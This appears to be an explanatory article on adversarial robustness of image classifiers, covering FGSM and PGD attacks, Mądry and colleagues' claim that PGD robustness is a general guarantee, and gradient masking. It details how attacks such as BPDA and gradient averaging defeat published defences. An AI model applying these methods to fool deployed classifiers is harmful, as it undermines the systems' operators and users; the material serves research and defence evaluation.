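# Robustness against first-order attacks: why it is not a general measure of security, and what attack-agnostic measures offer

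## Adversarial examples and what it means to measure robustness

Adversarial robustness is a machine learning model's ability to keep giving correct answers when someone deliberately changes its inputs to make it fail. Researchers have studied it most in image recognition. In *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) shifted the pixels of a photograph by about the smallest step that an 8-bit image file can record, and GoogLeNet, a leading image recognition network of the time, gave the picture a different label. The altered photograph is an adversarial example, which is an input that someone has deliberately changed, within stated limits, so that the model gets it wrong. The US standards agency NIST (2025) classes making such inputs as an evasion attack, which happens after training, when the model is already in use. In a poisoning attack, the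 attacker instead tampers with the training data or the model itself.

Researchers usually test whether a model resists such changes by attacking it and counting the failures. *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (Mądry, Makelov and colleagues, 2017) proposes resistance to one family of attacks, those that follow the model's gradients, as "a natural and broad security guarantee". Whether this resistance provides such a guarantee depends on what an attack can measure.

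### Classifiers, losses and allowed changes

A classifier is a function that takes an input x, such as the list of an image's pixel values, and returns a label. Most neural classifiers compute a score for every possible label and return the label with the highest score. A loss function L(θ, x, y) measures how far the output of a model with parameters θ is from the correct label y. Training adjusts the parameters, which are numbers, to make the average loss over a set of labelled examples small. Gambella, Ghaddar and Naoum-Sawaya (2019) call this average the empirical risk in *Optimization Problems for Machine Learning*.

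An attacker can use the same method but keep the parameters fixed and change the input. The gradient of the loss with respect to the input, written ∇ₓL, gives the rate at which the loss rises as each pixel's value increases. Changing each pixel in the direction given by the sign of its entry raises the loss, at least when the changes are small enough.

An attacker who may change anything could simply swap the picture for another one, so the definition needs a limit. The perturbation set S is the set of changes δ that an attacker may make. Usually S holds all changes of size at most ε (epsilon) in some norm, a norm being a way of measuring the size of a list of numbers. Three norms recur, and Weng, Zhang and colleagues (2018), in *Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, define them in the standard way:

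- l1: the sum of the absolute changes, ‖δ‖₁ = Σ|δᵢ|
- l2: the ordinary Euclidean length, ‖δ‖₂ = √(Σδᵢ²)
- l-infinity: the largest change to any single entry, ‖δ‖∞ = max|δᵢ|

Suppose one attacker changes 100 pixels by 0.01 each and another changes a single pixel by 1. Both changes have size 1 in l1. The second also has size 1 in l2 and l-infinity, but the first has size 0.1 in l2 and 0.01 in l-infinity. A limit in l-infinity therefore suits an attacker who changes every pixel slightly, while a limit in l1 allows an attacker to change a few pixels a lot.

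Most experiments on this subject use two small image collections. MNIST contains greyscale images of handwritten digits, and CIFAR-10 contains small colour images in ten categories such as cats and trucks. Mądry and colleagues used l-infinity limits of 0.3 on MNIST, where pixel values run from 0 to 1, and of 8 on CIFAR-10, where they run from 0 to 255. The MNIST limit is large, but people can still read the altered digits because the pixels mostly encode "ink" or "no ink". If the limit were above 0.5, an attacker could turn any MNIST image uniform grey, and no classifier could identify the digit.

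The perturbation set is one part of a threat model, which also covers the attacker's goals, knowledge and resources. NIST distinguishes white-box attackers, who have full knowledge of the system, from black-box attackers, who have little or none and may only be able to submit inputs and see the outputs. Gray-box attackers fall in between; for instance, they may know a model's architecture but not its parameters. Evaluators often assume a white-box attacker, even though this is often unrealistic, to test how the system performs in the worst case.

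### Two attacks that follow the gradient

The simplest gradient attack is the fast gradient sign method, or FGSM, which Goodfellow and colleagues introduced. It takes one step:

x′ = x + ε · sign(∇ₓL(θ, x, y))

The sign function discards the magnitude of each gradient entry, so every pixel with a non-zero gradient moves by the full ε in the direction that raises the loss. If the loss were linear in the input, no other change of l-infinity size ε would raise it more.

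Projected gradient descent, or PGD, takes many smaller steps and recomputes the gradient after each one:

xᵗ⁺¹ = Π(xᵗ + α · sign(∇ₓL(θ, xᵗ, y)))

Here α is the step size and Π is a projection, which moves any point outside the perturbation set to the nearest allowed point. For an l-infinity limit, the projection clips each pixel to within ε of its original value and to the valid range. The method is called "descent" because climbing the loss is the same as descending its negative. Mądry and colleagues started PGD from a random point near the original image, and in stronger tests they restarted it from several random points and kept the best result. On MNIST, their basic version took 40 steps of size 0.01.

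FGSM and PGD are first-order attacks, meaning they use only the loss and its gradient with respect to the input. Both look for the worst change whose size is at most a fixed ε. Other attacks, which *AttackBench* (Cinà, Rony and colleagues, 2024) calls minimum-norm attacks, look for the smallest change that makes the model fail.

### Three accuracies and a distance

A model's true robust accuracy is the share of test inputs that it classifies correctly under every change in the perturbation set. An input does not count if even one of the infinitely many allowed changes causes a misclassification. Tjeng, Xiao and Tedrake (2017) call the same quantity adversarial accuracy in *Evaluating Robustness of Neural Networks with Mixed Integer Programming*.

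Because evaluators cannot test every allowed change to an input, they mostly report one of two substitutes. Accuracy under attack is the share of inputs that the model still classifies correctly after a particular attack. Certified accuracy is the share that the model is proven to classify correctly under every allowed change.

The three stand in a fixed order. Let C be the set of test inputs with a valid proof, R the set of inputs that are in fact robust, and A the set of inputs that survive the attack. A valid proof for an input means that the input is robust, so C lies inside R. If an input is robust, no allowed change fools the model on it, and an attack that keeps to allowed changes must fail; so R lies inside A. Dividing the sizes of the three sets by the number of test inputs gives

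certified accuracy ≤ true robust accuracy ≤ accuracy under attack.

The argument holds as long as the proofs are sound and the attack stays within the perturbation set, even if the proofs are loose and the attack is weak.

For some small networks, Tjeng and colleagues' solver settled every test input, either by proving that no adversarial example existed within the limit or by finding one. For one MNIST network at an l-infinity limit of 0.4, the true robust accuracy was 51.02%. Accuracy under PGD was 60.78%, almost ten percentage points too high, while an earlier certification method could prove only 37.51%, more than thirteen points below the true figure. PGD's error was much smaller for a network of the same design trained and tested at a limit of 0.1, where it missed adversarial examples on only about 0.25% of the test set.

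Minimum distortion is a related measure that does not require a fixed ε. It is the size, in a chosen norm, of the smallest change to an input that makes the model misclassify it. A successful attack gives an upper bound on this distance, and a certificate gives a lower bound. An input is robust at limit ε when its minimum distortion is larger than ε, so the minimum distortions of all test inputs determine the true robust accuracy at every ε. Cinà and colleagues therefore evaluate attacks by the whole curve of accuracy against ε, since a single point may not reveal that an attack keeps failing at large ε.

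### Why a failed attack proves nothing by itself

When an attack succeeds, anyone can check the result by running the model on the input it found. A failed attack shows only that one search, run for a certain time with certain settings, found no adversarial example. This could be because the model is robust or because the search was poor.

*Adversarial Risk and the Dangers of Evaluating Against Weak Attacks* (Uesato, O'Donoghue and colleagues, 2018) defines the true adversarial risk as the average, over the data, of the highest loss that any allowed change to the input can cause. Papers report a surrogate risk, which uses only the change that a particular attack f finds. Uesato and colleagues call the difference between the two the model's obscurity to f. It cannot be negative, so any error makes the model look more robust than it is. Ordinary test loss is an unbiased estimate that gets more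 accurate with a larger test set, but a larger test set does not correct the error from adversarial examples that the attack consistently misses. Uesato and colleagues suggest asking whether the evaluation would have detected adversarial inputs if the model had them.

An attack can fail to find an adversarial example that exists for many reasons. The model may show gradient masking, meaning that its gradients do not lead to the adversarial examples. The attack may have had too few steps. Its implementation may also contain programming errors. Cinà and colleagues found five such errors when they ran 102 implementations of 20 gradient attacks, and some implementations of the same attack gave significantly different results.

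The same model's measured accuracy can fall just because the attack is more thorough. Mądry and colleagues trained an MNIST model to resist PGD, and its accuracy was 95.6% under FGSM, 93.2% under PGD with 40 steps, and 89.3% under PGD with 100 steps and 20 restarts. Each figure is an upper bound on the model's accuracy under the strongest possible attack. The lowest is the most informative of the three, but a better attack could produce a lower one.

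### What attacks need to know

An attack can be improved by changing its method as well as by running it for longer. *Decision-Based Adversarial Attacks* (Brendel, Rauber and Bethge, 2017) sorts attacks by the information they use, and those that use the least rely only on the label the model returns. The paper introduces one such attack, the Boundary Attack, which starts from an image that the model already misclassifies, possibly pure noise. It then takes random steps along the border between right and wrong answers, keeping only those that leave the image misclassified, and gradually moves towards the original image. HopSkipJump, which *Rectifying Adversarial Examples Using Their Vulnerabilities* (2026) describes, is less random. It samples labels around a point near the border to estimate the border's orientation, and combines that estimate with a binary search.

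Score-based attacks use the model's output scores as well as its label. Uesato and colleagues used a method called SPSA, which compares the scores for two copies of the image, one with a small random pattern added and one with the same pattern subtracted. The difference estimates the slope in that direction. SPSA averages over many patterns to choose a step, then applies a projection as in PGD. Because the estimate uses moves of finite size, it can detect a slope that the exact gradient does not capture, since the gradient describes only an infinitesimal neighbourhood.

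Both kinds are gradient-free attacks. Transfer attacks, which build adversarial examples on a substitute model and then try them on the target, are another option when access is limited. An attack with less information is not necessarily weaker. On VGG-19, a standard image network, Brendel and colleagues' Boundary Attack found changes about half as large, in median squared l2 distance, as those found by Carlini and Wagner's well-known gradient attack. DeepFool, another gradient attack, found smaller changes than either.

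Second-order attacks use second derivatives, which describe how the gradient changes from point to point. *On Norm-Agnostic Robustness of Adversarial Training* (2019) motivates them by noting that adversarial training often flattens the loss around the training images, and where the gradient is close to zero, an attack can use the curvature instead. Computing the Hessian, the full matrix of second derivatives, takes a lot of computation, so *Hessian-Free Second-Order Adversarial Examples for Adversarial Learning* (2022) approximates its effect from the difference between gradients at two nearby points. Such an attack uses only gradients and is therefore still first-order in the strict sense, which suggests that the line between the two classes is less sharp than their names imply. Second-order information also has not reliably made attacks stronger. In *Hessian-based Analysis of Large Batch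 Training and Robustness to Adversaries* (2018), second-order attacks performed well on MNIST but were weaker than variants of the gradient attacks in most of the CIFAR-10 experiments.

### A case where gradients are enough

For a linear classifier, a single gradient determines how any change to the input affects the score. For example, a classifier with two features might compute the score s(x) = 3x₁ − 4x₂ + b and answer "yes" when the score is above zero. If an input's correct label is "yes" and its score is 2, then its margin, the score's distance from zero, is 2. A change δ alters the score by 3δ₁ − 4δ₂, so an attacker has to choose δ to lower the score by 2 to reach the decision boundary.

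The smallest δ that lowers the score by 2 depends on the norm. In l2, the most efficient direction is opposite the weight vector (3, −4), which has Euclidean length 5. The minimum distortion is therefore 2/5, achieved by δ = (−0.24, 0.32). In l-infinity, the attacker can change both inputs by the full amount t, which lowers the score by 3t + 4t = 7t, so the minimum is 2/7. In l1, the most efficient attack changes only the input whose weight is larger in magnitude. This lowers the score by 4 per unit of change, so the minimum is 2/4.

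The gradient of the usual logistic loss is a positive multiple of (−3, 4) at every input. Its signs are (−1, +1), so FGSM reaches the worst point within the l-infinity limit in one step for any ε, and PGD could not improve on it. Goodfellow and colleagues point out that FGSM is exact for logistic regression in general, where the worst change lowers the margin by ε times the l1 norm of the weights. With hundreds of pixels, that norm can be large even if every weight is small. Their logistic model for telling threes from sevens had an error rate of 1.6% on the original images and 99% after an FGSM step with ε = 0.25.

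The minimum distortion depends on the norm, and so can the ranking of two models. A second classifier with weights (5, 0) and the same margin of 2 has a minimum distortion of 2/5 in all three norms. It ties with the first classifier in l2, but is more robust in l-infinity (0.40 against 0.29) and less robust in l1 (0.40 against 0.50).

A deep network's gradient changes as the input moves, so the slope at the start need not lead to the worst case. Many deep networks are piecewise linear, and *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) reports that an image and its FGSM counterpart usually lie on different linear pieces, with more bends along the FGSM direction than along a random one. PGD can then miss an adversarial example, as *On the Effectiveness of Interval Bound Propagation for Training Verifiably Robust Models* (2018) shows with one MNIST image of an eight. The network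 still classified the image correctly after 200 steps of PGD with 10 restarts at a limit of 0.1, but an exact solver found a change within the same limit that made the network classify it as a two. The altered image was in a corner of the allowed region, and over much of that region the gradients led elsewhere.

A linear classifier's minimum distortion in any norm can be computed directly from its weights. For a deep network, Weng and colleagues show that dividing the margin by the slope gives only a lower bound. The slope here is the local Lipschitz constant, the steepest rate of change anywhere in a region around the input. This constant is hard to compute for a large network, and it differs from one norm to the next.

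## The claim that security against first-order attacks is enough

Mądry and colleagues knew that a deep network's gradients need not lead to the worst allowed change, but argued in 2017 that this matters little in practice. In their experiments, PGD reached about the same loss wherever it started. They conjectured that no other gradient attack would do much better, so a network trained to withstand PGD would withstand other gradient attacks too. The argument has shaped most later work on defences. *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment* (2026) still describes adversarial training, in which a network learns from adversarial examples, as the dominant framework.

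### Robustness as a min-max problem

The argument starts from a definition. Mądry and colleagues wrote the goal of robust training as

min over θ of ρ(θ), where ρ(θ) = E [ max over δ ∈ S of L(θ, x + δ, y) ]

The inner maximum represents the attacker, who looks for the allowed change δ that most raises the loss on a given image x with label y. E stands for the average over images and labels, and ρ(θ) is the quantity that Uesato and colleagues later called the true adversarial risk. The outer minimum represents the defender, who chooses parameters θ to keep this average low. Work on problems of this form in robust optimisation goes back to the statistician Abraham Wald in the 1940s.

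A low enough ρ would guarantee security within S. Suppose the loss is cross-entropy, which is minus the natural logarithm of the probability that the model gives to the correct label. When the loss is below ln 2, or about 0.69, that probability is above one half, so the model's prediction is correct. An image whose worst-case loss is below 0.69 is therefore robust to every change in S. Since the loss is never negative, at most a share ρ/0.69 of images can have a worst-case loss of 0.69 or more. If ρ were 0.07, the true robust accuracy would be at least about 90%, whatever method the attacker used.

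This reasoning relies on finding the true inner maximum, which PGD may not reach, so its validity depends on how close PGD comes. There was good reason to expect PGD to do badly, because the loss of a deep network is not a concave function of the input and can have many separate peaks. Earlier researchers had concluded that the inner problem was intractable and replaced the loss with a linear approximation, which leads to FGSM.

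### One hundred thousand starting points

Mądry and colleagues tested this on five images from MNIST and five from CIFAR-10. For each one, they started PGD from 100,000 random points in the l-infinity ball around the image, and ran each attack until the loss levelled off. They did this for both normally trained networks and networks trained against PGD. For each image and network, the final losses formed a narrow cluster without outliers. These losses were much lower for the networks trained against PGD.

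The runs reached many distinct local maxima of similar height. Their end points were about as far from one another as random points in the ball, and the directions to them were close to perpendicular. Between two end points the loss dipped, but it stayed well above its value at a random point. The maxima resemble the many local minima of similar depth that a network's training loss is commonly believed to have.

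The runs also levelled off after a small number of steps, but this has not held for every later model. *Stop Walking in Circles! Bailing Out Early in Projected Gradient Descent* (2025) notes that strong PGD attacks may need thousands of iterations to estimate robustness accurately.

If none of 100,000 random restarts reaches a much higher peak, then the starting points that lead to one probably make up less than about 0.003% of the ball. In many dimensions, a region can be nearly as wide as the ball and still fill a smaller share of it than that. An MNIST image has 784 pixels, so a cube inside the l-infinity ball with sides 98% as long as the ball's own would hold only 0.98⁷⁸⁴ of its volume, or about one part in 7.6 million, and 100,000 random starts would almost certainly all miss it. The regions from which PGD reaches a given peak are not cubes, and they may be much larger than the peak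 itself. Still, random sampling gives little evidence about peaks that PGD reaches only from a very small fraction of the ball. Mądry and colleagues acknowledged that their experiment did not exclude "isolated maxima with much larger function value", but wrote that it did suggest such maxima are hard to find with first-order methods.

Restarts that reach similar losses can also differ in whether they fool the model. With ten labels, a cross-entropy loss below 0.69 guarantees a correct answer and a loss above ln 10, about 2.30, guarantees a wrong one. If an image's losses cluster between these values, where the answer can be right or wrong, one restart may fool the model while another fails.

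### From PGD to all attacks

"Robust" can mean at least three things in this argument, and they differ greatly in strength:

- **Robust to PGD:** PGD, with a stated number of steps and restarts, finds no adversarial example.
- **Robust to first-order attacks:** no attack that relies on the loss and its gradient finds one.
- **Robust to every allowed change:** no adversarial example exists in S.

Anyone can establish robustness to PGD by running it. The conjecture extends this to all first-order attacks, including those that nobody had yet invented. Its support is the narrow cluster of losses that PGD produced on ten images, together with the other attacks that Mądry and colleagues tried.

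The argument does not show that a network robust to first-order attacks is robust to every allowed change. Mądry and colleagues reasoned that because machine learning researchers solve the vast majority of their optimisation problems with first-order methods, an attacker would probably use one too. They concluded that robustness to PGD would bring robustness to a range of attacks that "encompasses all current approaches". They expected attackers without access to the gradients to do even worse. Their conclusion about PGD concerns what attackers could do in 2017, so it could become false without any change to the network.

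The abstract of Mądry and colleagues' paper makes the readings easy to confuse. It first describes a guarantee that would "protect against any adversary", which is true of a low ρ, and then security against a first-order adversary, which is a weaker property. Later papers differ in what they infer from robustness to PGD. *Adversarial Examples*, a survey by Serban, Poll and Visser (2018), calls PGD with restarts the "complete first order adversary" and limits the inference to attacks of that class. *Adversarial Robustness of Vision in Open Foundation Models* (2025) goes further and credits Mądry and colleagues with arguing that PGD can find the worst-case perturbation within the threat model, although they had conjectured only that other gradient methods would not do significantly better than PGD.

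Training also relies on the premise that reducing the loss at the point PGD finds will lower ρ. Mądry and colleagues ran PGD on each training image from a random start, then adjusted θ to reduce the loss at the point where PGD ended. Danskin's theorem, a classic result in optimisation, justifies this when the loss is continuously differentiable and the point is a true maximum. Neither condition holds for their networks. They addressed the second by restricting S to a smaller set in which the loss is highest at PGD's end point. The theorem then shows that training reduces the worst loss within that set, but not whether it reduces the loss at a higher peak elsewhere. *On the Convergence and Robustness of Adversarial Training* (2021) proves convergence for the whole procedure, but it also assumes an approximate solution to the inner problem.

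### The results in 2017

The networks trained in this way were far more robust than anything before them. Mądry and colleagues reported these accuracies, with l-infinity limits of 0.3 for MNIST and 8 out of 255 for CIFAR-10:

| Test | MNIST | CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|
| Original images | 98.8% | 87.3% |
| FGSM | 95.6% | 56.1% |
| Strongest PGD | 89.3% | 45.8% |
| Strongest PGD transferred from a second copy of the network | 95.7% | 64.2% |

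The strongest PGD attack took 100 steps with 20 restarts on MNIST and 20 steps on CIFAR-10. With ordinary training, the same CIFAR-10 architecture classified 95.2% of the original images correctly, but only 3.5% after 20 steps of PGD. Training against PGD therefore lowered accuracy on the original images by about eight percentage points. Robustness also required large networks. When Mądry and colleagues trained very small networks against PGD, the networks gave every image the same label.

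Mądry and colleagues called the CIFAR-10 result "still far from satisfactory", and later models have improved on it. On RobustBench, a public leaderboard, the CIFAR-10 entries ranked around twelfth to fifteenth keep 64.6% to 66.1% accuracy under a tougher set of attacks at the same limit.

All of these figures apply to changes within the l-infinity limit. *Attacking the Madry Defense Model with L1-based Adversarial Examples* (Sharma and Chen, 2017) and *Towards the First Adversarially Robust Neural Network Model on MNIST* (Schott, Rauber and colleagues, 2018) report fooling the MNIST network with changes measured in other norms. Schott and colleagues nevertheless called the network's l-infinity result "a great success".

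### Later attacks within the same limit

Mądry and colleagues invited other researchers to prove them wrong. They published their code, kept the weights of one MNIST network secret until October 2017, and then ran a leaderboard for white-box attacks on it, *mnist challenge* (2017), which accepted entries until May 2022. Their own starting entries reduced the network's accuracy to 92.52% with a single run of PGD and to 89.62% with 50 restarts, so the restarts fooled it on 290 more of the 10,000 test images. That is a lot for an attack whose runs are all supposed to reach about the same loss, and it fits the point that small differences in loss can decide the label.

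*Distributionally Adversarial Attack* (Zheng, Chen and Ren, 2018) introduced the best-known improvement. Its attack changes a batch of images together, whereas PGD treats each image separately. To each image's gradient, it adds a weighted average of the gradients of similar images in the batch and a term that pushes the image away from those similar images. If the weight on these additions is zero, the attack reduces to PGD. It uses only the loss and its gradient, so the conjecture covers it. With 200 steps and 50 restarts for each attack, it lowered the MNIST network's accuracy to 88.79%, compared with 89.49% for PGD.

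The conjecture rules out only first-order attacks that are "significantly better" than PGD, and a difference of seventy images out of 10,000 hardly qualifies. On CIFAR-10 the difference in a single run was even smaller, 44.98% against 45.09%. The gap was wider on Fashion-MNIST, a set of small clothing images, where Zheng and colleagues reduced the accuracy of a network they had trained against PGD to 65.70%, while PGD reduced it to 68.54%. How close PGD comes to the best first-order attack seems to vary with the data and the network, which makes a universal claim harder to defend.

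The lowest accuracy on the MNIST leaderboard is 88.00%, from August 2021. After nearly four years of attacks, that is only 1.62 percentage points below the figure for PGD with 50 restarts. One of the successful entries, Square Attack at 88.25%, uses no gradients. Few defences from that period have held up so well, and the 2017 prediction was close to right for this network and perturbation set.

### Tests against exact answers

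A leaderboard compares attacks only with one another, but Carlini, Katz and colleagues (2017), in *Provably Minimally-Distorted Adversarial Examples*, compared a gradient attack with the minimum distortion needed to fool the network. They narrowed down that minimum by running Reluplex, an exact solver like that of Tjeng and colleagues, at different distances. Reluplex could handle only small networks, so they trained one with fewer than 100 hidden units on MNIST. They took ten images and tried to make the network misclassify each as each of the nine other digits, first with Carlini and Wagner's gradient attack and then with the solver.

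In the cases that the solver finished, the attack came within about 12% of the l-infinity minimum on average. Carlini and colleagues took this as support for the view that first-order attacks are "universal". But the gap varied widely, and in many cases the true minimum was 30% or 40% smaller than the change the attack had found, because the gradient first led away from the nearest adversarial example and the search settled on a worse one. Starting from random nearby points did not help much, but after a small step towards the example the solver had found, the attack reached it. An isolated maximum would behave this way, because an attack could reach it easily from the right starting point but would be very unlikely to find that point by restarting at random.

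They then trained the same small network against PGD. In the 35 cases that the solver finished for both versions, the average minimum distortion rose from 0.039 to 0.165, a factor of 4.2. This is better evidence for adversarial training than any failed attack, because it holds against every possible attack on those images. It does not show that PGD measures robustness accurately, and PGD clearly failed to do so on one of Tjeng and colleagues' networks.

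### When PGD provably succeeds

Theory partly explains why PGD works as well as it does. In *Towards Understanding the Dynamics of the First-Order Adversaries*, Deng, He and colleagues (2020) studied a network with one hidden layer, random weights and a squared-error loss, whose input an attacker may change within a small l2 ball. They proved that, with high probability, projected gradient steps end close to a local maximum of the loss after a number of iterations that grows only polynomially as the step size shrinks.

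The proof first shows that the gradient does not vanish inside the ball, so each step that stays inside makes progress and the search soon reaches the surface. It then shows that the surface has no saddle points, which are flat places that are not maxima, so the search can get stuck there only at a local maximum. Deng and colleagues also found that the local maxima have more similar values when the inputs have a smaller scale, which may explain part of the clustering that Mądry and colleagues saw.

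The theorem holds only under demanding conditions. The number of hidden units m must grow at least as fast as d^(5/2), where d is the number of inputs. For the 784 pixels of MNIST, that is about 17 million units, leaving aside an unknown constant. The limit ε must shrink roughly as 1/(log m)². More important for the claim, the theorem applies to an untrained network and guarantees only a local maximum, which may not be the highest one.

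*Practical Convex Formulation of Robust One-hidden-layer Neural Network Training* (2021) points out that PGD is not guaranteed to find the worst case, even for trained networks with one hidden layer, and reports experiments in which gradient methods were very sensitive to the starting point.

### The comparison with cryptography

Mądry and colleagues likened their first-order attacker to the polynomially bounded adversary of modern cryptography. The cryptographic adversary may use any algorithm whose running time grows no faster than some polynomial in a security parameter, such as the length of the key. Both definitions limit the attacker so that the defender can make a guarantee, but the cryptographic definition limits how long the attacker may compute, while the first-order definition limits what information the attack uses.

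In principle, restricting only the attacker's information provides very little security. An attacker with unlimited evaluations of the loss could try every 8-bit image within the perturbation limit and would find any adversarial example among them. There are too many such images for this to be practical, but then the amount of computation required protects the network, and the conjecture does not specify that amount.

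With a realistic budget, the first-order class has the opposite defect, because it excludes efficient methods that do not follow gradients. Parity functions, which indicate whether the number of ones among certain bits is odd or even, provide an example. *Hardness of Learning Fixed Parities with Neural Networks* (2025) proves that a noisy form of gradient descent fails to train a network on these functions, because the gradient is so small almost everywhere that the search amounts to a random walk. Yet Gaussian elimination, a standard method for solving linear equations, can recover the relevant bits from examples in polynomial time. This example concerns training a network, not attacking one, but it shows that other methods can efficiently solve a problem on which gradient methods fail.

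Cryptographers also need a reason to believe that the attacker's problem is hard. *Adversarially Robust Learning Could Leverage Computational Hardness* (2019) constructs a classifier for which such a reason exists. Each input comes with a digital signature, and the classifier rejects any input whose signature does not match. An attacker would have to forge a signature to change the input without being caught. If forgery is infeasible in polynomial time, the classifier's error under attack exceeds its ordinary error by at most a negligible amount. An attacker with unlimited computing power can still defeat it. The example is artificial, since ordinary inputs such as photographs of road signs do not come with signatures, but it includes a proof, missing from the argument for PGD, that fooling the classifier means solving a separate problem that people have good grounds to think is hard.

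In cryptography, the defender does not influence how hard forgery is. A cryptographer draws a key at random and does not tune it until a particular attack fails. Adversarial training does tune the model this way. The attacker searches the surface L(θ, x + δ, y), and training adjusts θ to lower the loss at the points that PGD reaches on that surface. The training loss can fall because the adversarial examples disappear or because PGD no longer finds them. *Get Global Guarantees* (2025) makes the related point that, after adversarial training, the attack used for evaluation may not be independent of the model.

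Mądry and colleagues trained a CIFAR-10 network on examples from FGSM, a weaker attack than PGD. Its accuracy was 95.1% under FGSM and 0.0% under seven steps of PGD, because it had learned to handle only the narrow set of changes that FGSM produces. They reasonably concluded that training needs a stronger attack, and later tests of their MNIST network suggest that PGD was strong enough there. But FGSM and PGD are both first-order attacks, so robustness against one first-order attack does not guarantee robustness against others. The case for PGD depends on how well it searches for adversarial examples, which has to be checked again for each new network.

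Their MNIST network also shows how training can change what the gradient reveals. After training, only three of the 32 filters in its first layer had any effect, and each of those had a single non-zero weight. Such a filter returns zero for any pixel below a threshold. If the pixel stays below the threshold even after an attacker adds the full ε, the filter blocks the change, whatever the attack. If the pixel starts just below the threshold, an allowed change could push it above, but the gradient through the filter is still zero. A first-order attack therefore cannot use the gradient at that pixel and filter to distinguish the two cases.

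## Why gradient attacks miss adversarial examples that exist

The zero gradients in Mądry and colleagues' MNIST network are a small case of gradient masking, since they can cause an attack to miss changes that would fool the network. A gradient attack has to compute the slope of the loss, and that slope must stay roughly accurate over the length of a step. The attack can fail if the loss is so close to zero that its gradient is rounded away, if the model contains operations whose output changes in jumps, if the model's answers are partly random, or if the loss curves so sharply that the slope changes too much from one point to the next.

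Some defences produce masking by design. In *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018) call these cases obfuscated gradients and report them in most of the defences they examined. Lee and Chandrakasan (2020) showed in *Rethinking Empirical Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness Using First-Order Attack Methods* that masking also occurs in networks not built to resist attacks.

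### A loss that rounds to zero

Cross-entropy approaches zero as a model becomes more confident in the correct label. With only two labels, let m be the amount by which the correct label's score exceeds the other one. The model then gives the correct label a probability p = 1/(1 + e⁻ᵐ), and the gradient of the loss with respect to the input is

∇ₓL = −(1 − p) ∇ₓm

If m is 9, the factor 1 − p is about 0.0001, which is harmless because FGSM and PGD keep only the sign of each gradient entry. Doubling all the weights and biases in the network's last layer doubles every score, so no image changes its label and every adversarial example still works. But m is now 18 and 1 − p is about 0.000000015, so a program that stores p as a 32-bit number rounds it to exactly 1. If the program computes the gradient from 1 − p, it gets zero, and the attack stays at its starting point.

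Lee and Chandrakasan found this in conventionally trained image classifiers. On one CIFAR-10 network, many of the images that FGSM failed to change successfully had a loss below 10⁻⁸. They modified the attack to lower the loss for the second most likely label instead of raising the loss for the correct one. The second label's loss is large and has a usable gradient. The allowed perturbations stay the same, and any misclassification still counts as a success. On another CIFAR-10 network, with an l-infinity limit of 4/255, this change reduced accuracy from 28.66% to 9.93% under FGSM and from 6.26% to 0.10% under PGD. Both versions of PGD used the same total number of restarts.

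Rounding can also distort comparisons between models. Lee and Chandrakasan trained networks of different widths and attacked them with PGD at an l2 limit of 1.0. The accuracies of the narrowest network and one sixteen times as wide differed by 10.14 percentage points. After they corrected the attack for tiny losses and non-differentiable operations, the difference was 0.41 points. Similarly, removing weights from a large network seemed to lower its accuracy under attack by more than 25 points, but the drop was less than one point under the corrected attacks. The denser network's apparent advantage had come mostly from rounding. These networks had ordinary training, so the results do not contradict Mądry and colleagues' finding that adversarial training needs large networks, but they show that a trend in accuracy under attack can be an artifact of the attack.

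### Operations that change in jumps

Software computes a gradient in two passes. The forward pass runs the input through the network to get the output, and the backward pass multiplies the layers' slopes together, from last to first. A staircase function has zero slope everywhere except at its jumps, where the slope is undefined, so a single layer of this kind makes the whole product zero away from the jumps.

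Thermometer encoding, a defence from 2018, applies such a staircase to the input. It replaces each pixel value with a row of zeros and ones, in which the k-th digit is 1 if the value exceeds k divided by the number of levels. With ten levels, 0.66 becomes 1111110000. 0.69 has the same code, but 0.71 has a seventh 1. A large enough change to the pixel therefore still changes what the network receives, even though the gradient at 0.66 is zero.

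Athalye and colleagues attacked such defences with a method they call Backward Pass Differentiable Approximation (BPDA). It leaves the forward pass unchanged, so the attack uses the defended model's real output. On the backward pass, it replaces the staircase function with a smooth one of roughly the same shape.

The simplest case is a defence that processes the image with some function g before passing it to a classifier f, where g(x) is close to x. JPEG compression is an example. Since g changes the image only slightly, the attacker treats its slope as 1, the slope of a function that changes nothing:

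∇ₓ f(g(x)) ≈ ∇f evaluated at g(x)

Suppose a preprocessing step g rounds each pixel to the nearest multiple of 0.25, so that a pixel at 0.60 becomes 0.50. The true gradient through g is zero, because a pixel at 0.61 also becomes 0.50. BPDA ignores the rounding when it computes the gradient, so it raises the original pixel if the classifier's gradient at the processed image points towards a brighter one. After three steps of 0.01, the pixel is at 0.63, which rounds to 0.75, so the classifier's input jumps by 0.25. Individual steps can be slightly wrong, so BPDA often needs more of them than ordinary PGD.

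Using the smooth stand-in on both passes is simpler, but the attacker is then searching for weaknesses in a different model. Athalye and colleagues found this method many times less effective against thermometer encoding and completely ineffective against another defence, PixelDefend.

Thermometer encoding also required a special attack, since ordinary PGD cannot run on the encoded pixels. Under that attack, a CIFAR-10 network with the encoding kept 50% accuracy at an l-infinity limit of 0.031, or about 8/255. BPDA reduced accuracy to 0% at that limit and to 1% at half of it. Adversarial training with the special attack had raised the defence's reported accuracy to 80%, but the network was robust mainly to that weaker attack. BPDA reduced its accuracy to 30%, well below what Mądry and colleagues' adversarial training achieves without any encoding.

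Ordinary networks also contain operations with corners, where the slope changes abruptly. A ReLU computes max(0, z), so its slope jumps from 0 to 1 at z = 0. Max pooling passes on only the largest of several neighbouring values, so it has a corner where a different value becomes the largest. Lee and Chandrakasan found that, in one CIFAR-10 network, an FGSM step of 8/255 moved 7.73% of the ReLUs and 20.60% of the max-pooling units across a corner. The gradient at the starting image is no longer quite accurate after these units switch.

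BPDA with smooth versions of both operations lowered accuracy under FGSM from 49.74% to 39.69% on one network trained on photographs of house numbers. Accuracy under PGD barely changed, from 4.06% to 3.79%. PGD takes smaller steps and recomputes the gradient after each, so it adjusts to most of the switches along the way.

### Randomness inside the model

A model that behaves randomly has a different gradient each time it runs. One defence for ImageNet, a large collection of photographs used to train classifiers, resizes each image to a random width between 299 and 330 pixels and places it at a random position in a frame of 331 by 331 pixels. There are 12,528 possible combinations of size and position. An attacker who optimises against one combination may produce a change that fails under the others.

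The defence's inventors tested it against a small, fixed selection of patterns, and 32.8% accuracy remained. They considered an attack on a much larger selection computationally impossible. But an attacker does not need to try every pattern at every step, because the gradient of an average is the average of the gradients:

∇ₓ E[f(t(x))] = E[∇ₓ f(t(x))]

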